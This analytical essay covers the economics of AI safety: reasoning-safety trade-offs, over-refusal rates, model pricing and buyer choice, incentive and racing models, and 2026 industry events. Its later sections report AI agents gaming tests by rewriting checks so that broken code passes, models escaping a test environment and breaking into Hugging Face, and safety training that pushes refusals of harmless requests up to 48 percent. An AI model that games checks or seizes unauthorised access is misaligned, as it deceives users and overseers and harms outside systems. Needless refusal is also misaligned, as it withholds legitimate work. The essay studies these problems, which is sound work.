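The studies use different tests, so scores can be compared only within each study. In the first study, training on short refusals made the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

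Later results suggest that much of the loss came from the method. Xie and colleagues suspected that refusals written by another model disrupt a model's reasoning because they are unlike its own writing. When the model rewrote the refusals in its own words, it recovered 30 of the 39 points it had lost. But with another set of refusals, rewriting recovered only 3 of 17 points. Rewriting also made the model slightly less safe on two tests and safer on two others.

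Sun and colleagues changed the training itself. At each step, they calculated which change to the model would most improve its safety and which would most improve its reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

new safety change = s − (s · r ÷ |r|²) r, whenever s · r is negative

Here s and r are lists of small changes to the model's parameters. If r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), the −3 would undo progress on reasoning, so it is replaced with 0 and the new safety change is (0, 4). This adjustment prevents conflict only for small steps, but it seems to have helped. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 1 point lower on a coding test.

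Although the average barely changed, some scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on that coding test. The models also got extra practice at reasoning during the safety training, which may have masked some of the performance lost to that training. A fairer comparison would be with a model that spent all of the extra training on reasoning.

The performance loss from safety training does appear to be shrinking. Sun and colleagues also trained their 14-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, a 2025 safety dataset, and its average score fell by 4.7 points. Their own method caused no drop on average. They were comparing their own work with a rival's, and two methods are far too few to establish a learning curve. But the result is consistent with *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, which concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming a loss is unavoidable.

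Developers can also work on safety earlier, through the data a model first learns from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to this data made the model better aligned, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The method needs no new algorithm. This matters because developers are also less likely to adopt a method that is hard to fit into their existing training.

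### Refusals and computing

A developer can lose business if safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests, even if the model scores as well as before. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 5 percent of the harmless requests in three tests before safety training and 48 percent afterwards. Training it on harmless examples as well brought this down to 22 percent, but its average score on two safety tests fell from 99 to 96 percent.

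Customers would see a much lower refusal rate than the tests show, because the tests concentrate on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If such requests make up 1 percent of all the requests a company receives, refusing 22 percent of them means refusing about 1 request in 450 overall. The share refused would be higher for a company selling to doctors or security researchers, who often ask such questions.

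Better training data can also reduce false alarms from safety filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that the AI developer Anthropic trained to screen requests and answers. In preliminary tests, these models raised fewer false alarms after being retrained on more kinds of harmless requests.

The computing for safety training can be very cheap. Huang and colleagues' training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for their largest model, which has 671 billion parameters, but this computing was probably still a small part of the cost of creating the model.

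Costs that recur with every request are likely to matter more than one-time costs. If a model writes 50 words of safety reasoning before each 500-word reply, it produces 10 percent more text. If a separate checker a twentieth of the main model's size reads everything, it adds about 5 percent to computing, because computing per word rises roughly in proportion to model size.

Developers could reduce the computing needed for screening by checking requests in two stages. Suppose a tiny checker adds 1 percent to computing and passes the most suspicious 5 percent of requests to a larger one, which would add 20 percent if it read everything. Together they add 2 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how screening could take much less computing even without better chips.

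### Safety that comes with capability

In 2024, researchers warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general gain in capability as progress on safety. Their test was whether a safety score rises along with models' general abilities. If it does, developers will probably improve it anyway while competing for customers. Sun and colleagues' results before safety training allow a rough version of this test:

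| Model size (parameters) | General score | Safe answers on StrongREJECT | Safe answers on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 33% | 56% |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 52% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 77% | 56% |

StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak both measure how models respond to harmful requests. Larger models were safer on StrongREJECT and most of the study's other safety tests, even though they weren't trained to be. But size made no difference on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. Three models from one family can't establish a general rule, but a company that reported only the first result could make its progress on safety look much broader than it was.

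Making a model more capable can also make it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' study, training a model to reason raised its general score by 23 points but more than tripled its share of harmful answers. Customers want better reasoning, so in that case developers had a commercial incentive to use training that made the model less safe.

### Which safety work resembles solar power

A lot of alignment work is part of making a good product. Customers benefit when a model follows instructions, gets facts right and doesn't delete their files by mistake. Developers will do much of this work on their own, as they did with RLHF, though they may stop improving reliability once customers wouldn't notice the difference.

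Some safety work produces a safer system that does the same job as a riskier one. For example, research software with steps people can check might replace software that gives only a final answer, and a training method that preserves reasoning can replace one that damages it. The comparison with solar power fits these cases best, because lower costs and better performance could be enough to make developers switch.

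Other safety work is an add-on, like a smokestack scrubber. Screening requests for help with weapons, testing a model for dangerous abilities and delaying its release mostly protect people who aren't customers. Lowering the cost of these measures helps, but developers would usually still save money by skipping them.

The same work can belong to more than one group. A bank may pay for a chatbot that refuses to insult its customers. Developers might use similar training to make a chatbot refuse to help with fraud, which a criminal won't pay for, and in that case the bank's money also helps protect the criminal's victims.

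Research into whether a model has the goals its developers intended is harder to classify. A model that only appears to have those goals could satisfy customers for years, so they would have little reason to pay for one that actually has them. Unless the research also makes models more useful, it is an add-on, and it may be the most important one if AI becomes much more capable than people.

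## Do buyers of AI choose the cheapest model, and do they pay for safety?

Safety work pays for itself if customers will spend more on a safer model or choose it over a cheaper rival. The AI market offers some evidence on whether they do, because many prices are public and buyers can switch models quickly. Some models also cost far less than others that score about as well, so buyers' choices test the idea that people adopt whatever is cheapest.

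### How companies buy AI

Chatbot users usually pay a monthly subscription or nothing. A business that wants AI in its own software connects to a model over the internet and pays by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Sellers charge one price for the tokens a customer sends and usually a higher one for the tokens the model writes. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million written, so a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost three-quarters of a cent.

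Only the owner of a closed model and its licensed partners can sell access to it, but anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. More than 20 companies compete to host some popular open-weight models.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects customers to hundreds of models of both kinds and publishes how much they use each one. Economists rely on its data because most AI companies keep such figures secret. But OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of spending on this kind of access in 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions, contracts signed directly with developers, and open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. Its customers are mostly young software businesses. Tokens also don't measure users or spending, as OpenRouter warns in *AI Model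 Rankings* (2026), so a free model can rank high without earning anything.

### How buyers respond to price

AI of a given ability has become much cheaper. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. *Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026) gives a fall of only 50-fold over three years, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. The estimates probably differ so much because Demirer and colleagues used the lowest price available at each moment, which few buyers may have paid.

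Customers spent the savings on better models throughout 2025, so the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million tokens sent.

Demirer and colleagues also compared open-weight and closed models with the same score on a general index of ability. After adjusting for the developer, the model's age and a few other features, they found that open-weight models cost about 87 percent less (a drop of 2 in the natural logarithm of the price). Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the difference at about 90 percent in the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

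Yet most customers chose closed models, even though open-weight models cost almost 90 percent less. The 2025 paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 percent, but its detailed results show the share rising to 45 percent that August before falling to 25 percent in December. The investor Tunguz (2025) gives a peak of 35 percent.

To estimate a price elasticity, the economists couldn't simply compare expensive models with cheap ones. Better models cost more and also attract more customers, which makes buyers look indifferent to price. They instead compared companies hosting the same open-weight model:

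log(tokens sold) = β × log(price) + speed and similar features + model-and-day effect + host-and-model effect

The model-and-day effect removes anything that changes demand for a model at every host, such as a good review. The host-and-model effect removes lasting differences between hosts, such as a better reputation. So β measures how much a host's sales of a model change, relative to other hosts of that model, when the host's price for it changes.

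The estimate of β is −1.11, with a margin of error from about −0.7 to −1.5. At that value, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes. This response seems weak, given that every host is selling the same model. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses a specific host, which should make buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Differences in speed may partly explain the weak response, since some hosts run the same model more than five times as fast as others.

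This elasticity doesn't measure how many customers would leave a closed model if an open-weight one became cheaper, or how much total AI use grows when prices fall. Some of the 12 percent comes from rival hosts, so total use should respond less to price, at least from one day to the next. Over several years it could respond much more, because companies need time to build products around AI.

### Twenty-five billion dollars

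Nagle and Yue studied how OpenRouter users chose between open-weight and closed models from May to September 2025. Closed models cost roughly six times as much, but they handled about 80 percent of tokens and took 96 percent of revenue. Open-weight models scored about 90 percent as well on a test of graduate-level science. In early 2025, they took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model, down from 27 a year earlier.

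Some popular closed models cost more and scored lower than an open-weight rival. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had far more use than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though it scored 67 percent on the science test to Qwen's 75 percent and cost $2 per million tokens to Qwen's $0.18.

For each week and each closed model, Nagle and Yue checked whether an open-weight model had both a higher score and a lower price. If so, they calculated what customers would have spent had they moved all of the closed model's use to it. On their middle estimate, switching would have cut OpenRouter customers' spending by 70.6 percent. If the same percentage applied to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion, buyers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

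The total is very uncertain, because Nagle and Yue extrapolate it from less than 1 percent of the market. They also assume that closed developers wouldn't cut their prices as customers left. They acknowledge that customers could have had some of the savings by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed model.

A bigger problem is that a small difference in scores can matter a lot. Mozilla's report gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 83.4 percent on a hard test of AI agents and the best open-weight model 67.9 percent, so the open-weight model fails almost twice as often. Suppose each task uses a million tokens at Nagle and Yue's average prices, and each failure costs $20 of a programmer's time.

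| Cost per task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Failures | 16.6% × $20 = $3.32 | 32.1% × $20 = $6.42 |
| Total | $5.18 | $6.65 |

The closed model is the better buy here, even though its tokens cost eight times as much. The open-weight model would be the better buy if a failure cost less than about $10.50. This trade-off can't explain why anyone chose GPT-4.1 over Qwen, unless the tests didn't measure something those customers cared about.

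### Why they paid more

Nagle and Yue suggest many reasons why companies don't use open-weight models more, similar to the reasons households pass up insulation. Companies adjust their instructions and software to the quirks of one model, so switching takes work. Some want an established supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some distrust Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models. Others haven't noticed that a better model exists, or wrongly believe that using an open-weight model makes their data public. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that a company can run such a model on its own servers, so the data never leaves them.

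Habit influenced which models customers used in 2025. About half of the companies buying models through Microsoft's cloud service used only one, and most of the others relied on a single model for more than 90 percent of their use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use on OpenRouter grew by about as much as use of Claude 3.5 fell, while use of other companies' models barely changed. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, argues that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in its launch month were still using it five months later, a much larger share than among customers who started later.

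But 60 percent had stopped using it, and buyers have since become readier to switch. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes a similar marketplace, where changing models takes one line of code. In July 2026, three in four of the marketplace's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Switching still takes some work, because the new model might need different instructions and more testing, but that difficulty is probably not the main reason for high prices.

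### What changed in 2026

Open-weight models now carry most of the tokens on both marketplaces.

| Period | Marketplace | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | not published |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 9% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |

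The OpenRouter figure for June comes from Tunguz and covers only models he could classify. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

OpenRouter's own ranking for mid-September shows a similar pattern. Eight of the ten most used models came from companies known for open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Nvidia, and these eight processed 76 percent of the top ten's tokens. The most used model was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models. By the second week of October, Chinese models held the top five places, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

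These are shares of a fast-growing market. In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*, 一色 (2026) calculated from OpenRouter's charts that its weekly tokens rose from 4.9 trillion to about 115 trillion in the year to early September 2026. If closed models' share fell from about 80 to 31 percent over that year, their weekly tokens still rose from 4 trillion to 36 trillion. Cheap models took most of the growth without reducing the use of expensive ones, much as solar power has often met new demand while old coal plants kept running.

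A wider price gap doesn't seem to explain the shift toward open-weight models. In August, they accounted for 56 percent of the tokens and 14 percent of the spending on Vercel's marketplace, so the average token from other models cost nearly eight times as much. Nagle and Yue found a gap of six to eight times on another marketplace in 2025, when open-weight models had a fifth of the tokens. The two marketplaces have different customers, but on Vercel's alone, open-weight models gained share between June and July even as the price gap narrowed from at least tenfold to about sixfold.

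Better models are a more likely explanation. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, released open-weight models built for long tasks, and customers paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for them. DeepSeek, meanwhile, took over a lot of the personal-assistant work previously done by Google's models. A low price attracted buyers once the model was good enough for the job.

Most of the money still goes to expensive models. In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's marketplace with 30 percent of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other providers. Vercel says buyers first decide how good a model the task needs, then look for a low price among the models that qualify. Most of the evidence fits that explanation. In August, nine in ten teams using Anthropic's most expensive model cut back on it, and the most common replacement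 was another Anthropic model at about half the price.

### Paying for safety

Some of Anthropic's customers may be paying extra for safety. Nagle and Yue list safety and alignment among the qualities that standard tests might miss, along with style and how often a model makes up facts. But sales figures can't confirm that customers are paying for safety, because they could equally be paying extra for ability on hard tasks, good customer support or a familiar name.

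If buyers pay for safety, they should pay the most where mistakes are most serious, but the evidence for this is mixed. *State of AI* finds that people using AI for finance and health pay more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and suggests that they want accuracy and reliability. But Demirer and colleagues found that legal users paid only $0.16 per million tokens sent, about the same as translators. People trying to raise a website's search ranking paid $1.40.

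A choice experiment could measure the demand for safety more directly. Researchers would offer buyers pairs of models that differ in price, ability and safety record, and estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Then:

willingness to pay for safety = effect of a safer record ÷ effect of a $1 lower price

If halving a model's rate of serious errors attracts survey respondents as much as cutting its price by 40 cents per million tokens, they value that improvement at 40 cents per million tokens. But people don't always buy what they choose in a survey, as supporters of plant-based meat have found. Asking managers whether safety matters is even less informative, since few would say no. A marketplace could run a better test by showing safety ratings to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves buy.

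### Can buyers see the difference?

Some differences in safety are very large. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. For example, an agent told to repair a program could cheat by rewriting the check so that the broken program passes.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
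|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a trusted brand isn't a reliable guide to how a particular model behaves.

Buyers could run their own tests, but they would miss a lot of cheating. Suppose the models cheat as often as they did in Gray Swan's tests, and a company gives each one 20 trial tasks and catches every instance of cheating. The company would almost certainly catch Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it would have a 43 percent chance of seeing no cheating from Claude Fable 5.2 and an 85 percent chance of seeing none from GPT-6.2 Astra, so it often couldn't tell those two apart. If it noticed only one in ten cheating runs, because the results of the others looked fine,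 it would have a 27 percent chance of seeing no cheating even from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

It is too early to know whether buyers will respond to the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the tenth most used model on OpenRouter in September, months before Gray Swan published its results. So a model can sell well while cheating often in tests, but its customers may not have known about the cheating.

Later sales figures will also be hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 belong to their companies' premium lines, while Google sells its Flash models as fast and cheap. If customers buy more of the premium models, they may be paying for ability rather than for the lower cheating rate. It would be most useful to compare sales of models with similar prices and abilities before and after the ratings came out.

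### Why hidden quality is undersupplied

In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they offer an average price for both, and owners of good cars stop selling.

AI developers could face a similar problem. Suppose a careful model costs $1.20 per million tokens to provide and a careless one $1.00. Buyers would pay $1.60 for a model they knew to be careful and $1.10 for one they knew to be careless. Care is worth 50 cents to buyers and adds 20 cents to the cost, so both buyers and developers could gain from it.

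Now suppose buyers can't tell the models apart and believe that half of them are careful. They will pay $1.35 for either kind, which leaves a careful developer with a profit of 15 cents and a careless one with 35 cents. A careful developer can therefore earn 20 cents more by becoming careless. As more do so, buyers expect fewer careful models and the price falls. Once fewer than a fifth of the models are careful, the price drops below $1.20 and the remaining careful developers lose money. The market ends up with only careless models, although every buyer would have paid the full cost of a careful one.

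Real buyers know more than that. They are repeat customers who talk to each other and drop a model that ruins their work, which gives developers a reason to fix frequent and obvious faults. The assumption that buyers can't judge quality fits rare or well-hidden faults much better. A customer may use an agent for a year before it does something disastrous, and may never learn that some of its apparent successes were fake. Dairies had the same problem when shoppers couldn't see the bacteria in milk.

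Published test results let a careful developer show buyers that its models are safe and charge for that safety. Independent audits and ratings would be the next step. But developers may then train their models to do well in the published scenarios without making them more honest elsewhere, much as many scrubbers once removed only as much sulphur as the law required.

For a test to affect purchases, buyers also have to care about what it measures. A bank has an obvious reason to pay for an AI agent that doesn't fake its results, but even perfect ratings would give it little reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

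## When does profit lead AI developers to invest in safety?

A developer seeking profit has a reason to pay for safety when accidents cost it money through lost customers, fines or a damaged reputation. How much it spends depends on how much of the harm it bears and on the price of safety work.

### The developer's share of the harm

Imagine a developer that chooses its safety effort, n, to make this total as small as possible:

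sB/n + pn

Here B sets the scale of the harm, s is the share of it that the developer bears, and p is the price of a unit of effort. Total harm is B/n, so doubling the effort halves it. The developer stops when another unit would cost as much as it saves:

sB/n² = p, so n = √(sB/p)

A developer's effort is proportional to the square root of s, the share of the harm it bears. A developer that bears 1 percent of the harm therefore makes a tenth of the effort it would make if it bore all of the harm, and that full effort is the level that would be best for everyone. The table assumes that B is $10 billion.

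| Developer's share of harm | Price per unit of effort | Units of effort | Safety spending | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 million | 10 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1% | $250,000 | 20 | $5 million | $500 million |
| 4% | $1 million | 20 | $20 million | $500 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

Cutting the price of effort by 75 percent halves the harm, and so does raising the share of the harm that the developer bears from 1 to 4 percent. At the lower price of $250,000 a unit, the best effort is 200 units, but a developer that bears 1 percent of the harm still makes only a tenth of that effort. A developer that bears none of the harm makes no effort at any price above zero.

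A developer would realistically pay for only a very small share of the harm from the worst accidents. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for more than 1 percent of a $1 trillion disaster, whatever a court orders.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They argue that labs keep the rewards of powerful AI while everyone else bears the gravest risks. That is plausible, but the spending ratio is weak evidence for it. In the table, the developer that spends least on safety causes no more harm than the one that spends most, because its safety work is cheap.

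### A provider and its competing customers

Many companies build products on a model that they rent from someone else. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't. They act in this order:

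1. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The provider has a reason to invest even though it pays nothing for accidents, because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model.

Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than is best for their industry as a whole. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not.

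The size of this effect depends on how similar the agencies are. Suppose there are five agencies, and an extra sale by one lowers each rival's price half as much as its own. If doubling safety effort halves accident costs, as in the first example, Tsoy's formulas imply that the agencies invest 53 percent more than would maximise the industry's profit. If customers' gains from lower prices are also counted, the agencies invest about 3 percent too little. Neither figure includes harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

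More competition doesn't necessarily mean more safety, though. In the same example, with five agencies instead of two, each invests about 17 percent less, because it sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

The provider may invest too little because it pays for all of its safety work but has to share the gains. If a $30 million investment would save each of five agencies $10 million, and the provider can collect half of those savings through higher fees, it gets $25 million and doesn't invest. The agencies could jointly pay the missing $5 million and still profit, but each negotiates separately and won't pay for its competitors' benefit. With twenty agencies, the provider would collect $100 million and invest, since the same investment makes the model safer for all of them.

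In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety. A standard for the agencies' chatbots has no effect if the chatbots already meet it. Otherwise, the agencies or the provider invest enough to meet it. When the standard applies to the provider, the agencies may cut their own spending on safety, but never by enough to make their chatbots less safe. A very strict standard can make AI unprofitable, so that agencies don't use it or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

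Tsoy's model covers frequent, relatively small errors that become steadily rarer as a developer trains on more safety data. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency that uses an AI model has little reason to care whether that AI could also help someone attack a power grid.

### When a weak standard backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring result. In their model, a developer builds a general AI system and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution. The table assumes an equal split.

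| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, a developer that invested nothing in safety would end up with a product with a safety level of 0.25 and half the revenue. A standard of 0.49 removes that risk, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself. The developer then stops investing and keeps almost all its revenue, leaving the specialist with almost no profit. A standard of 0.38 cuts final safety by nearly a quarter.

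Standards that apply to both companies double safety and raise each company's profit by a third. The companies wouldn't reach this level of safety by themselves, because each pays the full cost of its extra effort but receives only half of the revenue from it. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' cost curves and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal seems to matter most. Laufer's developer has already secured its share of the revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, and a firm facing a large safety bill will pay a lower fee. If Laufer's two companies kept the same cost curves but negotiated a flat fee after the developer had invested, the weak standard would no longer backfire.

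In practice, a large customer can renegotiate when an AI model turns out to need a lot of extra work, which is closer to Tsoy's model. Small customers usually pay a published price per token, which neither economic model describes well.

### Racing to be first

Both models leave out the advantage of finishing before a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

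A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses:

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second most capable team. In the next table, μ is 1, so a team that drops all its precautions can make up for even the largest gap in capability.

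| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Risk if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk here, as most people would expect. The risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind can't be careful without risking its lead.

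These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, but several AI companies now make money, and the company in second place can still sell a lot. That should weaken the pressure to cut corners on safety, unless developers expect a later system to give its owner a decisive lead.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a race in which developers divide their computing between performance and safety:

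odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Performance is proportional to the computing used for it, raised to the power β. The exponent θ, which represents the safety tax, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing used for both safety and performance doubles performance. The odds of avoiding disaster then improve by 41 percent if θ is 0.5, but halve if θ is 2, which raises a 10 percent risk of disaster to 18 percent.

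Jensen and colleagues find that, in their model of identical developers, more expensive computing makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They solved the model numerically for many settings but didn't prove the result in general. Nobody has measured θ for dangerous systems, so governments can't use the model to decide whether to make chips more expensive.

They also considered what happens when only one developer gets cheaper computing. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because competitors can't keep up and the developer can be careful and still win. A smaller discount can increase the risk by intensifying the race. The first result assumes that developers want only to win. A developer that also profits from better performance might still sacrifice safety for it.

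### Cheaper safety and bigger risks

In the first example, cheaper safety always reduces harm because the scale of the harm, B, stays the same. But a developer with better safeguards may release a more powerful model or give it access to more systems, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Putting the developer's chosen effort into B/n gives:

total harm = √(Bp/s)

If the price of safety falls by 75 percent, total harm halves as long as B doesn't change. If B quadruples, the improvement disappears, and if B grows by more than that, cheaper safety leaves people worse off.

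The stakes are also fixed in Armstrong and colleagues' race, so the risk falls there too when precautions slow teams less. Halving the speed that teams lose to precautions has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, this lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent.

The worst case is a developer that wrongly thinks safety has become easy. If the developer in the first example believes its effort works four times as well as it does, it makes half as much effort and total harm doubles. Jensen and colleagues reach a related conclusion about subsidies. If only the winner can cause a disaster and two developers disagree enough about how hard safety is, subsidizing the one that thinks it is harder is safer than subsidizing the other. If that developer is only slightly more cautious, subsidizing it can increase the risk, because its rival puts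 less effort into safety to keep up.

Cheaper safety is therefore most likely to help when something else limits how powerful or widely used the next system can be, and when developers can test whether their safeguards work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

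Cost also mattered. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards, including filters for requests about biological weapons, by itself and "at reasonable costs", but warned that stronger ones might be impossible without other companies and governments. For example, it cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It also blamed slow government action and tests that couldn't settle how dangerous a model was.

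Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing one, a careless one has a 20 percent chance, and they are equally likely to win.

| Who can cause a disaster | Risk if both continue | Risk if the careful one stops |
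|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 15% | 20% |
| Either developer | 28% | 20% |

Anthropic's argument works in the first case and fails in the second, if the careless developer carries on as before. The accidents of 2026 look more like the second case, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to win anything first. In July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A careful developer may still do good by publishing safety research or influencing laws, which the table leaves out.

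Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to. It kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are taking the same measures. One would expect developers in a race to prefer such commitments.

A developer can lose business by refusing a customer on safety grounds. In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic had refused on safety grounds to go along with the department. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

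### Holding models back

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, and slowed work on it. It also paused some training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reports. The race models don't predict these steps. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing at the "critical" level. Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

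OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed it, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If staff leave after accidents, the developer bears a larger share of the harm (s in the first example).

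The delay was short. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, and said it would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. The same week, Anthropic updated its models after customers complained that they cost too much and refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These complaints show which faults customers notice, though reducing needless refusals doesn't make a model less safe.

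A company can also keep a model private without giving up its benefits. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). So keeping a model unreleased is weak evidence that a company has sacrificed something for safety. An unreleased model can also still cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

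In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some employees wanted training to stop, others thought the problems were fixable, and some feared that executives would put profit first, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

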